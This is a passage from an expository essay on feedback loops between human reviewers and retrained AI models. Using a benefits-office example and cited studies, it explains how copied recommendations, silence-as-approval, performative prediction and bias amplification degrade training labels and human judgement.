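| 0.5 | 85.5% | 82.5% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 97.1% | 80.5% | 81% |

Further down the table, the model appears to improve while the labels get worse. At the lower adoption rates in the experiments, an approval is still decent evidence. The calculation also assumes that people copy good and bad advice equally often. If they copied 95% of right recommendations and 70% of wrong ones, an approval would raise the probability that a recommendation is right to 84%, so even a modest ability to tell them apart helps more than it might seem to.

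Adding people doesn't help much when they all see the same suggestion. At an adoption rate of 0.9, two operators would agree with each other in about 95% of cases, compared with 75% unassisted. Suppose the office takes a majority vote of five, as in the New York experiment, and each operator copies the suggestion or judges the case independently of the others. An unassisted panel would be right in 97% of cases and an assisted panel in 80.1%. The assisted panel would be right slightly less often than a single assisted operator, because when the recommendation is wrong, anyone who notices is nearly always outvoted.

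### When people and models make the same mistakes

Assuming independent errors is optimistic, because some cases are hard for everyone and a model trained on an office's past decisions will have learnt some of its caseworkers' mistakes. If the operators' overall accuracy is still 85% but they would catch only half of the system's mistakes unaided, they must be right in about 94% of the cases the system gets right. The adoption rate is again 0.9.

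| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 97.1% | 98.5% |
| Labels correct | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Recommendation right, given an approval | 81.2% | 80.7% |
| Recommendation right, given that an unaided operator agrees | 96% | 88% |
| Recommendation right, given an override | 41% | 33% |

With so much copying, an approval already carried almost no information, so shared errors hardly change that. They mainly make unassisted labels less informative. An office that collected independent opinions would still be overconfident if it assumed they were as informative as the first column implies. Overrides become rarer, at 1.5% of cases, and each is stronger evidence that the system was wrong.

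The correlation can also run the other way. The hotline workers in Allegheny County had information from the call that the tool lacked, and people in that position may be most accurate on the cases that the system gets wrong. If they agreed with a suggestion without having seen it, the suggestion would then be correct more than 96% of the time. At an adoption rate of 0.9, the suggestions they approved would still be correct about 81% of the time.

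A second model is a poor substitute for a second person if both models make the same mistakes. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama against GPT-4's labels, its F1 was .62, well above either model's score against the unaided crowd. This suggests that the models shared an interpretation of the labels that the crowd did not, though it doesn't prove that the models were wrong. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that language models used to grade other systems can produce inflated results if their judgements leak into the systems they grade, and it recommends human annotators as an independent guard. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) adds that people who review a grade the model has already proposed anchor on it, and that any grader trained or calibrated on the reviewed grades inherits this bias.

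### Counting the same evidence twice

The 96% figure is wrong because of double counting. When a caseworker copies the system's assessment of a claim, the office receives the same evidence a second time. By treating the copy as separate evidence, the office multiplies the odds by 5.7 when it should multiply them by 1.08. It would take about 24 such approvals, all from different people and with no overrides, to equal one independent confirmation.

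The same problem can arise when the suggestion comes from a person instead of a machine. The US National Center for Health Statistics used to have a second clerk check the first clerk's coding of death certificates. For data from 1970 onwards, three clerks coded a sample of certificates separately and a computer compared the results. Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, explain that the centre considered the new method more reliable because a verifier who sees the original codes tends to be biased towards them. Survey statisticians call the older method dependent verification. It understated error rates, for the same reason that the benefits office's model looks better than it is.

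Economists have studied a related loss of information among people who watch one another choose. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models of what the latter three called *informational cascades*. In Banerjee's example, a hundred people choose between two restaurants, A and B, and all start with a slight reason to prefer A. Ninety-nine of them have private information that B is better, and one has equally good information that A is. If that one person chooses first, he goes to A. The next person infers what he knew, which cancels out her own information, so she follows the initial preference and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her own information was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. All hundred end up at A, although their combined information overwhelmingly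 favors B.

Each of them behaves sensibly, but whether an operator who copies the system is also being sensible depends on how accurate the system is. In the illustration above, copying is a mistake because her own judgement is right more often than the system's, so she should back it when the two differ. If the system's accuracy rises to 90%, the system is right in 61% of the cases where they disagree. If she has only a yes-or-no impression of each case, she then does best by following every recommendation, which makes 90% of the decisions correct, compared with the 85% she would manage alone.

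But her approval then has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, because she would have given it whatever she thought. Her unassisted judgement would have been informative: agreement would have raised the office's confidence from 90% to 98%, and disagreement would have lowered it to 61%. So the behaviour that is best for today's claimant can leave the next model with nothing to learn from. An operator who knows when she is unusually sure can reduce this conflict by overriding only in those cases, but she can't remove it, because her weaker doubts still go unrecorded.

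In the economists' models, diners understand that followers' choices carry no information, so a long queue at A makes them no more confident than a short one. But an office that counts approvals of the system's suggestions as independent votes grows more confident with each one. If it then retrains the system on those approvals, it carries the error into the next round.

### Silence as approval

Some systems learn from people who give no explicit labels. A supervisor watches a robot work, takes the controls when it goes wrong, and then hands them back. Several earlier methods learnt only from the periods when the human was in control. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, also used the periods when the robot was in control, reasoning that an expert who does not intervene has "implicitly labeled" the robot's actions as good enough.

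Their method learns a cost for each action in each situation from three kinds of recorded actions. Actions taken while the supervisor stays silent must have a cost below some threshold, and the robot's last actions before a takeover must have a cost above it. While the supervisor has control, the action they choose must have a lower cost than the alternatives. A robot car learnt to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert driving, about a minute's worth, so silence can be very informative.

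The method assumes that the supervisor takes over as soon as the robot leaves the acceptable range. The same ratio as before shows how much depends on this:

likelihood ratio of silence = P(no intervention if the action is good) / P(no intervention if it is bad).

If a supervisor interrupts 95% of bad actions and 5% of good ones, a good action is 19 times as likely as a bad one to go uninterrupted (0.95/0.05). For a supervisor who has stopped paying attention, and interrupts only 10% of bad actions and 1% of good ones, the ratio is 1.1 (0.99/0.90). These figures are invented, but a safety driver who has watched a car behave well for hours is probably closer to the second supervisor, and a recording of an hour without interventions looks the same for both.

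Even an attentive supervisor takes time to react, and what the robot does in the meantime may be recorded as good actions. Spencer and colleagues allow for this by marking the last part of the robot's run before a takeover as bad. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) found in simulation that robots learn less overall from delayed interventions than from prompt ones, and that giving the learning method the approximate length of the delays helps.

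A more general remedy is to model the supervisor. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) explicitly models how interventions come about and uses that model to learn from both their presence and their absence. Anything inferred from the absence of an intervention is only as reliable as the model of the supervisor. *RLIF* (2023), which also learns from the timing of interventions, uses simulated experts who step in only with a certain probability when they see a sufficiently better action. The paper acknowledges that this may not fully represent real human behaviour, and adds a test in which a person supervises a robot inserting a peg.

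People also differ in what they mean by silence. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020), a survey of robots that learn from human feedback, describes some trainers who reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, and others who punish mistakes and ignore correct actions. A robot that takes silence for approval would treat every mistake the first kind of trainer ignored as a correct action.

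Interventions can also be wrong. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of remote-controlling robots supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled, and between 52% and 70% of their corrections were better than the robot's own action. A supervisor who watches for stalling could well miss a robot that is making smooth progress towards the wrong result.

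The benefits office would face the same problem if it recorded claims that no caseworker opened as approved by a human because nobody stopped the payment. Caseworkers can't stop a bad claim without opening the file, so an unopened claim is equally likely to go unstopped whether it is good or bad. The lack of a stop therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and for these claims the office would be training its next model only on the old model's recommendations.

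## What happens over repeated rounds of retraining?

Over several rounds of retraining, a copied mistake can fade, persist indefinitely or spread. The outcome depends on how often caseworkers copy the system and on how the model turns the labels it has learnt from into a recommendation, a choice the office may never have considered.

Suppose the benefits office receives many claims from tenants who share a flat. Under the old rules, most of these claims broke a condition, and caseworkers flagged 80% of them. The government then changed the rules, and most are now valid. Caseworkers know about the change and would flag only 20% without the model's recommendations, but the office trained its model on the old decisions.

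### A model that follows the proportions

Let m be the probability that the system recommends flagging a claim of this type. In a share a of cases, the caseworker records the recommendation, which is "flag" with probability m. In the rest, the caseworker decides independently and flags with probability h. If the next model recommends flagging as often as the labels did, its probability m′ is

m′ = a × m + (1 − a) × h.

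Subtracting h from both sides gives

m′ − h = a × (m − h),

so each round multiplies the gap between the model and the caseworkers' own judgement by a. The table shows how often the system would recommend flagging a shared-flat claim, starting from 80%.

| Adoption rate | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Rounds to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32% | 20% | 20% | under 1 |
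| 0.5 | 50% | 22% | 20% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 68% | 40% | 26% | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 74% | 55% | 41% | 6.6 |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | never |

At an adoption rate of 0.9, an office that retrained every six months would need more than three years to halve the gap. The process ends when m equals h. The model is then at a *stable point*, meaning that retraining no longer changes it, whether or not it is right. If caseworkers copy every recommendation, every value of m is a stable point, and the model keeps applying the repealed rule forever.

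In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) derives an equation of the same form for language models that train on a mixture of fresh human text and their predecessors' output, with the share of model-written text in place of *a*. Hardt calls the part of the data that doesn't depend on the model a "stable signal" and proves that retraining can converge on it even when it is weak. If clicks on a platform were 90% due to display ranking and 10% due to item quality, repeated retraining would eventually settle on quality.

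In the benefits office, the stable signal is the caseworkers' unaided judgement. Retraining can therefore bring the model back in line with that judgement, but the model can't learn anything the caseworkers have missed. The equation also assumes that their judgement stays the same, but it may change if they learn from the system too.

Adoption could also rise as caseworkers come to trust the system. Hardt shows that the model still reaches the stable signal if the share of claims caseworkers judge independently, added up over all future rounds, grows without limit. If that share starts at 10% and halves each round, the total stays finite and about four fifths of the original gap remains permanently, even though caseworkers still judge some claims independently in every round.

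Keeping old data slows the correction even more. Suppose the office starts with as many old labels as it collects in each round, and keeps them all. At an adoption rate of 0.9, Hardt's formula for accumulating data leaves 81% of the gap after ten rounds, compared with 35% if the office trains only on the latest labels. Halving the gap while keeping all the data would take roughly 1,500 rounds. The old labels slow the correction because the rules have changed since they were made. If the rules had stayed the same, labels from before the system arrived would be worth keeping, because people made them without its recommendations.

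Hardt's analysis also suggests a way to estimate a without asking anyone for an unaided judgement. Each change in the model is a times the previous one, so three consecutive models are enough. If the system recommended flagging 80%, then 74%, then 68.6% of shared-flat claims, the changes are 6 and 5.4 points, so a is 5.4/6 = 0.9. The method fails if the model has stopped changing or if adoption changes between rounds, as Hardt notes for the general case. It also needs a lot of data. With 1,000 such claims per round, chance alone would shift each figure by about 1.4 points, too much to distinguish an adoption rate of 0.9 from one of 0.6.

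### A model that follows the majority

Many systems that recommend "yes" or "no" choose whichever answer is more likely for each case. If caseworkers flagged 74% of the shared-flat claims, a model that has learnt this will usually recommend flagging all of them.

Every caseworker who handles a shared-flat claim then sees the same recommendation, so the share of labels that say "flag" is simply the agreement rate,

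a + (1 − a) × h.

If this exceeds 1/2, the majority of labels still say "flag", and the next model recommends it again. Solving for a, the wrong recommendation persists when

a > (1/2 − h) / (1 − h).

With h = 0.2, the threshold is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, which is well within the range of adoption rates in the experiments. At an adoption rate of 50%, caseworkers flag 600 of every 1,000 shared-flat claims and override the system on the other 400. A model that followed the proportions would nearly match the caseworkers' own judgment after five rounds. A model that follows the majority keeps recommending a flag for every claim, so the 400 overrides spare those claimants an investigation but don't change what the system recommends for the next 1,000.

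The threshold is lower where caseworkers are more divided. If 40% of them would wrongly flag a claim unaided, an adoption rate of 17% is enough to make the wrong recommendation permanent. Mistakes are therefore most likely to persist on difficult claims.

Following the majority also has advantages. If adoption is below the threshold, the next model stops recommending "flag" for these claims, whereas a model that followed the proportions would keep flagging 20% of them. Correct recommendations can also persist. Suppose 60% of caseworkers would wrongly flag some other type of claim, and the system correctly recommends letting it through. The share of "flag" labels is then (1 − a) × 0.6. As long as adoption exceeds 17%, this share stays below half, so the next model keeps the correct recommendation and helps protect claimants from a common human mistake.

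For the shared-flat claims, if adoption is above 37.5%, both "always flag" and "always let through" are stable points. The system stays at whichever one it starts from, so the first model's quality matters far more than it would if the model followed the proportions.

### Performative prediction

Researchers have studied repeated retraining in a more general form since Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put it on a mathematical footing. They describe a model by its parameters θ and write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once somebody deploys that model. With ℓ for the model's loss on a case Z, the performative risk is

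PR(θ) = expected value of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on data that the model itself has influenced. Such a model can be good in two senses. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of any model. A *performatively stable* model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

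Their biased-coin example shows how the value that retraining settles on can differ from the performatively optimal one. People come in two kinds, coded as X = +1 and X = −1. The model predicts an outcome with probability 1/2 + θX, but its actual probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ measures the real difference between the two kinds of people and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. Each retraining gives θ′ = μ + εθ, which settles at μ/(1 − ε), while the performatively optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε).

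When μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the outcome would happen to 70% of people with X = +1 if no one made a prediction. The stable model predicts 75%, which is exactly right because the prediction raises the rate to 75%. The optimal model predicts 83%, but the outcome happens to only 77%. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because pushing people towards one outcome makes them easier to predict. Minimising performative risk can therefore lead a developer to choose a model whose predicted probabilities don't match the actual rates.

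**When retraining converges.** Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a unique stable point if

ε < γ/β.

In this general result, ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount. γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For a benefits-office model that follows the proportions and minimises squared error, β/γ equals 1 and ε equals a, so the condition reduces to a < 1, which agrees with the table.

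A model that recommends the majority label doesn't meet the condition. When the share of "flag" labels is close to a half, a tiny change in what the model has learnt reverses the recommendation and changes a large share of the next labels, so no finite ε bounds the change in labels relative to the change in the model.

Without the condition, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 1/2, and 1 whenever it predicts less. The model's predictions then alternate between 1 and 0 forever as it is retrained. A traffic forecast could behave a little like this if drivers always avoided the road predicted to be busy.

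Old data can be useful in such cases. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that training on data from several earlier rounds reaches a stable point for a broader class of problems than training on the latest round alone, and reports faster convergence on several benchmarks. Averaging over several rounds should damp a model that overshoots. Old data slow the benefits office's model because it approaches the caseworkers' judgement from one side, without overshooting.

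**Feedback that adds to the outcome.** A recommendation replaces a caseworker's judgement when the caseworker copies it, but a prediction on a video platform can add to the outcome. In Hardt's example, a platform displays videos more prominently if it expects people to watch them for longer. Suppose people would watch a video for 2 minutes without extra promotion, and each predicted minute adds 0.9 minutes of viewing. Repeated retraining settles on a prediction of 20 minutes, because 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20. The prediction then matches the actual viewing time perfectly, but both are ten times what the viewing time would be without the extra promotion.

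If promotion works equally well for all videos, their order is still right, and Hardt stresses that this order survives retraining. It may not survive if promotion works better for some videos than for others, a case Hardt also covers. A rival video that people would watch for 3 minutes, but that gains only 0.5 minutes per predicted minute, settles at 6 minutes. The platform would then rank the less appealing video above it.

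### Why a stable model can be a bad one

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any available model. The proof uses a simple artificial problem. The model is a single number θ, the data it produces are always z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz, where lower is better. (The paper uses general constants, and the values here are chosen for convenience.) Each retraining on data from the current model multiplies θ by 0.75.

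Starting from θ = 1, the sequence is 1, 0.75, 0.56 and so on down to 0. The performative risk is −0.25θ², so it rises from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 and finally to 0, the worst value possible. Each new model is the best one for the latest data but does worse than its predecessor once deployed. A developer who compared the old and new models on the same data would approve every update.

Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models must lie within a certain distance of each other. Miller and colleagues point out that this distance can be large enough to make the guarantee useless. They compare a stable model to someone in an online echo chamber, whose ideas are approved of there but may not be reasonable elsewhere.

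The same thing can happen with the shared-flat claims. At an adoption rate of 50%, "always flag" matches 60% of the labels that result from using it, while "always let through" would match 90% of the labels that result from using it. Both rules are stable, so retraining can't move an office from the first to the second.

Even the better of these scores measures agreement with labels, and none of the formulas includes the ground truth. If 80% of caseworkers had misunderstood the new rules, "always let through" would still match 90% of the labels, and it would be wrong. Perdomo and colleagues mostly have in mind outcomes that really happen, such as a loan default. In their setting, a low risk at least means correct predictions of real events, which it doesn't when the label is somebody's opinion.

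An organisation can also misjudge its model if it watches only the people it already has data on. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose existing and potential users both react to its predictions. In the worst case, the existing users' reactions make the predictions come true while the wider population's reactions make them false, so the model looks best on the data the developer holds. They prove a trade-off between using predictions to change the world and learning from the world.

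### Do operators improve on the model?

Sühr and colleagues define a *collaborative characteristic function*, which gives the quality of operators' decisions when they have help from a model of a given quality. Both qualities mean closeness to the ground truth, so the firm, which doesn't know the ground truth, can't plot this function.

On the 45-degree line, decisions are exactly as good as the model. Where the curve lies above this line, people improve on the recommendations. Sühr and colleagues assume that the firm has enough data to reproduce those decisions perfectly, so the next model is as good as the decisions were. People then improve on that model too, and quality rises each round until it reaches a stable point where the curve meets the line. Where the curve lies below the line, people make the recommendations worse, and quality falls each round. A continuous curve meets the line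 at least once and may do so several times. The firm can't tell which stable point it has reached or whether quality rose or fell on the way there.

The small model from the previous section, in which operators copy right and wrong recommendations equally often, gives one such curve. If q is the model's accuracy and u is the operators' unaided accuracy, the share of correct labels is

a × q + (1 − a) × u,

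a straight line that crosses the 45-degree line at q = u. With u = 85% and a = 0.9, a model that starts at 80% improves to 80.5%, then 80.95%, and eventually approaches 85%. But a model that starts at 95% falls to 94% after one round and also ends up at 85%. Copying without discrimination slows both the improvement and the decline, and the system finishes no better than the people it was supposed to help.

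The outcome is very different if people can tell good recommendations from bad ones, even slightly. In the next table, u stays at 85% and the model starts at 80%. The only difference between rows is which recommendations operators copy.

| What operators copy | Model after one round | Stable point |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of all recommendations | 80.5% | 85% |
| 95% of right ones, 70% of wrong ones | 84.5% | 97% |
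| 70% of right ones, 95% of wrong ones | 77.3% | 49% |

In the middle row, operators still accept most wrong recommendations, but the loop produces a model far better than its operators. The last row would describe work where mistakes look more convincing than right answers, which is probably uncommon for a whole job but might well be true of certain kinds of case. The overall adoption rate isn't enough to predict whether retraining will improve or worsen the model, so a manager who wants to know needs to compare how often operators copy right recommendations with how often they copy wrong ones.

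These figures rely on the assumption that a new model is exactly as good as its labels, which is often untrue. Random mistakes can cancel out in training. If, for each type of claim, 85% of caseworkers would be right, a model that follows the majority could become right about every type in a single round, as long as adoption is below 41%. Above 41%, it would stay wrong about every type it was already wrong about and remain at 80% indefinitely, even though the office's labels would be slightly better than the model in every round.

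### The knapsack experiment

Sühr and colleagues estimated part of a collaborative characteristic function in an online experiment. The analysis covers 1,289 of the 1,408 participants. Each participant solved ten knapsack problems, with three minutes for each. They chose from 18 items with different weights and values, trying to pack the most valuable load without exceeding a weight limit. These problems are hard for people, but a computer can find the best answer, so the researchers could score each load by its value as a share of the best possible value.

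Some participants worked unaided, and the rest saw recommendations from one of six models, whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92%. With the weakest model, participants scored 89.4%, far better than the model but slightly worse than the 90.9% that comparable participants scored without help, though this last difference could be chance. With the strongest model, participants scored 92.6%, about the same as the model.

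The curve therefore lies above the 45-degree line until the two meet at around 92%. A firm that started with the 72% model would have labels scoring about 89% after one round and close to 92% after two, so a poor first model would do little lasting harm. Participants' scores rose by only about 3 points as the model's rose by 20, so on average they depended on its quality much less than a caseworker who copies 90% of recommendations would.

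That path is an inference, because participants never used a model trained on earlier participants' answers. Testing that would have required one experiment after another, so Sühr and colleagues trained all six models on optimal solutions and used them as stand-ins for successive rounds. They later checked that models trained on participants' answers also cover a wide range of quality, but their theory allows two equally good models to affect people differently. A model trained on people's answers would probably make the kinds of mistakes that people make, and participants might have found those harder to notice. With real retraining, results could therefore stop improving before they reach 92%.

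The task was also unusually favourable because the screen displayed the values of both the participant's load and the recommended one, so anyone could compare them and submit the better. Many still submitted the worse one. As the models improved, people followed their recommendations more often, but when they departed from one, they were more likely to submit a worse load. If everyone had submitted the better load, the stable point would have been above 92%. A caseworker has no such display, and the curve for housing claims could plausibly fall below the line over part of its range.

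The researchers also varied participants' pay, from no bonus to 20 pence for each percentage point above 70%, and found no effect on performance. They tested this only on people who worked without recommendations, so the experiment doesn't show whether a bonus would make people check a model more carefully.

### Why sampling keeps bias down

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) actually retrained models over many rounds, although with computers in place of operators. Their scenario was a website where some users tag their photos by hand and others accept a model's automatic tags. A developer later collects all the tagged photos and trains a new model on them.

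Suppose photos of female health workers don't show who is a doctor and who is a nurse, and two thirds of the existing tags are "nurse". A model that always gives the most likely answer tags every new photo "nurse", so nurses become more common in the next training set. A model that samples its answers, randomly choosing "nurse" two thirds of the time, leaves the proportions as they were. But if the existing tags are correct, the first model is right about 67% of the time and the second about 56%, so developers have a good reason to prefer the first.

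Taori and Hashimoto call a training method *consistently calibrated* if the bias in the model's answers stays within some margin δ of the bias in its training data. They prove that the total growth in bias, over any number of rounds, is then at most

δ × (all new labels per round / new human labels per round).

If model-made tags correspond to copied recommendations, human labels make up a share 1 − a of the total, and the limit is δ/(1 − a). The equation for a model that follows the proportions gives the same result. If each round also adds an error of δ, the equation becomes m′ = a × m + (1 − a) × h + δ, and the model settles δ/(1 − a) away from h. With a = 0.9, a one-point error in each round can add up to ten points.

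A model that matches the proportions in its labels exactly has δ = 0 and adds no bias of its own, while one that always recommends the majority label has a large δ. For the shared-flat claims at 50% adoption, 60% of labels are "flag" and the model always recommends flagging, a difference of 40 points. Dividing by 1 − a gives 80 points, the difference between always flagging and the caseworkers' own rate of 20%.

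The experiments mostly followed this pattern. In each of those described here, the model supplied 80% of the new labels.

- **Dogs.** Half the pictures in the training set showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 points.
- **Women in photographs.** For activities such as cooking, where about 70% of the people in the original data were women, the first model already predicted "woman" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds it did so 97% of the time. For activities with mostly men, the bias grew in the other direction.
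- **Quotation marks.** A small language model completed sentences for 13 rounds. When it sampled its words, the average number of quotation marks per completion went from 0.4 to 0.6. When it searched for the most likely text, the number went from 2.5 to 5.7.

The picture classifier was stable even though it always gave its top answer, as models that amplify bias do. Taori and Hashimoto explain this by an earlier finding that classifiers which fit their training data almost perfectly tend to reproduce the proportions in those data, much as a sampler would. To test this, they deliberately overfitted the language model. The quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, even though the model still searched for the most likely text. It also became far worse at predicting new text, so few developers would want this as a remedy.

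The picture classifier's accuracy rose by 1.6 points over the 90 rounds because the training set grew tenfold. Its bias also increased, but a developer who monitored only accuracy would have seen nothing wrong.

Taori and Hashimoto measured bias against the original human labels, so a model can be stable by this measure and still preserve any prejudice in those labels. They also added the model's answers to the training data without human review. In a real office, the share of labels copied from the model would depend on the caseworkers and could change from one round to the next.

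### Annotators who work through several rounds

Some annotation projects run the loop with real people and expect it to improve the model. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a parser analyses a batch of medieval Latin sentences and an expert corrects every analysis by hand. A new parser then trains from scratch on all the sentences corrected so far and analyses the next batch. The parser doesn't affect which sentences are in each batch, so the problem of selection doesn't arise. Because each parser starts afresh, any difference between rounds comes from the data.

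In this design, the expert may anchor on the parser's output, as the trained annotators did in Berzak and colleagues' experiment. If the test sentences are also corrected parser output, this will cause part of the rise in scores from round to round. Testing on sentences that somebody has analysed from scratch would avoid this.

*From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar cycle for labelling images, with a second model that looks for defective annotations. The developers also replace this second model in every round. If it trains on labels in which people copied the first model's mistakes, it could gradually stop recognising those mistakes as defects.

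Another way to help annotators is to show them where the model is unsure. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) argues that this could create a reinforcing cycle, in which better-targeted corrections improve the model and the improved model targets the next corrections more accurately. It also warns that people may stop inspecting whatever the model marks as certain. They would then accept nearly all of the model's confident mistakes but fewer of its doubtful ones, so retraining would remove the doubtful mistakes and leave the confident ones.

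*Learning from Disagreement* (2026), which proposes training clinical systems on doctors' overrides, warns of a similar danger from a doctor who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them. That doctor's approvals reinforce whatever the system already recommends until it learns to discount them. Giving more weight to the most capable doctors helps only if those doctors don't share a bias; otherwise the system learns the bias faster.

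The same proposal describes how a correct recommendation could disappear permanently. If enough doctors reject it, the system stops showing it. Doctors can then no longer accept or override it, so the data from later rounds contains no evidence that dropping it was a mistake.

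## What happens when people also learn from the system?

The retraining equations in the previous section kept h fixed, which assumes that years of reading the system's recommendations don't change how caseworkers judge claims. In practice, caseworkers might come to see claims the way the system does. Researchers can distinguish this learning from copying by looking at the judgements people make before they see the system's answer for a case.

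### From a slight bias to a larger one

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) took this approach in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In the central one, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces, each array for half a second, and decided whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The researchers had blended sad and happy photographs in known proportions, so every array had a correct answer, and exactly half of the arrays were more sad. Participants called 53% of the arrays more sad. The bias was strongest in the first block of trials, when they called 57% more sad, and the figure fell to about 52% after that.

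The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on the group's 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, half of which were more sad. The network classified 65% of the arrays as more sad.

Finally, 50 new people judged 150 arrays alone and another 300 with the network. For each of the 300, they answered first, then saw the network's answer and could switch. Alone, they called 49.9% of arrays "more sad". With the network, 56.3% of their first answers were "more sad", rising from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. They gave each first answer before seeing the network's answer for that array, so copying can't explain the rise.

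Glickman and Sharot suspected that the network had exaggerated the bias because people's answers were so inconsistent. They tested this by training the network on other sets of labels. In the table, bias is the percentage of "more sad" answers minus 50.

| Training labels | Labels correct | Bias in labels | Bias in network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 3 |
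| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers with a slight bias | 50% | 3 | 50 |

The network reproduced the small bias when trained on accurate labels, but when the labels were random and could not be predicted from the pictures, it gave the more common answer every time. A benefits office would therefore risk exaggerating bias most on claims where its caseworkers are least consistent.

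The network trained on participants' answers was also slightly more accurate than the participants, at 66% compared with 63%, although its bias was five times theirs.

### Learning from people and learning from machines

The researchers repeated the experiment with people in the network's place. A second group saw 100 of the first group's answers and then judged ten new arrays each. They classified 54.8% of the arrays as "more sad", which was not reliably different from the first group's 53%. Another group's first judgements hardly changed when they saw the second group's answers.

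Two more groups saw answers from one source that the researchers labelled as coming from the other. The last column shows how far first judgements moved towards "more sad" compared with before the interaction.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched when contradicted | Change in first judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Network | 33% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Person | 17% | 3.9 points |
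| People | Network | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11% | 0.9 points (could be chance) |

People were much more likely to switch to an answer labelled as an AI's, whether it came from the network or from other people. But those who saw human answers with an AI label learnt less bias than those who saw the network's answers with the same label, although they switched almost as often. How often people defer to a system is therefore a poor guide to how much they learn from it. Glickman and Sharot point out that a network's answers are less noisy than people's, which makes any pattern in them easier to pick up.

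People can also learn a good pattern from a system. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving right, and then saw an algorithm's estimate. With an accurate algorithm, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With an algorithm whose estimates were about 25 points too high, people's estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. The two algorithms influenced people equally by the researchers' measure, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

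A third experiment involved Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator that produced white men 85% of the time when asked for pictures of a financial manager. Participants were shown six faces and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose a white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A control group who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

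Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, in which small errors grow into much larger ones. However, they did not retrain a network on the shifted answers, so they showed only one turn of the loop, from people to a network and on to other people. The first network amplified a bias of 3 points, so a second might have gone well past 65%, but this is untested. They also did not establish how long the bias lasts once people stop seeing the network's answers.

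### When both sides move

To add learning to the benefits office's equations, let people move a fraction b of the way towards the model in each round:

m′ = a × m + (1 − a) × h,

h′ = (1 − b) × h + b × m.

As before, the model starts by recommending a flag for 80% of shared-flat claims, and caseworkers would flag 20% unaided. Adoption is 0.9. If b is only 0.05, the two develop like this:

| Round | System recommends flagging | Caseworkers would flag unaided | System if caseworkers never learnt |
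|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 74% | 23% | 74% |
| 5 | 58% | 31% | 55% |
| 10 | 48% | 36% | 41% |
| Eventually | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

m′ − h′ = (a − b) × (m − h),

so the disagreement shrinks by 15% a round instead of 10%. It disappears sooner because the caseworkers have given up part of their position. They now wrongly flag twice as many of these claims as they would have at the start, and nobody has shown that either side was right.

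Where they meet depends on how fast each side moves:

meeting point = (b × starting m + (1 − a) × starting h) / (b + 1 − a).

With these numbers, the meeting point is (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.15 = 0.4, or 40%. Lowering adoption from 0.9 to 0.5 brings it down to about 25%, and so does lowering b to 0.01 while keeping adoption at 0.9. If caseworkers copy everything, the model never changes and their own opinions drift to 80%.

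Any value is now stable if the model and the caseworkers share it, so the first model has a permanent effect. Hardt's stable signal no longer exists, because the caseworkers' judgement also depends on the model.

The loop also becomes harder to detect from the logs. In cases where the system recommends a flag, overrides fall from 8% to 6%, although adoption hasn't changed. Estimating adoption from three successive models now gives a − b, or 0.85, so the office would think its caseworkers were copying the system less than they are.

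Information from outside the loop can restore the right answer. Suppose appeal rulings on shared-flat claims pull caseworkers 1% of the way back to 20% in each round. Then 20% is the only stable point again. But once the caseworkers and the system nearly agree, halving the remaining error takes more than a hundred rounds, so an office couldn't rely on a pull that weak.

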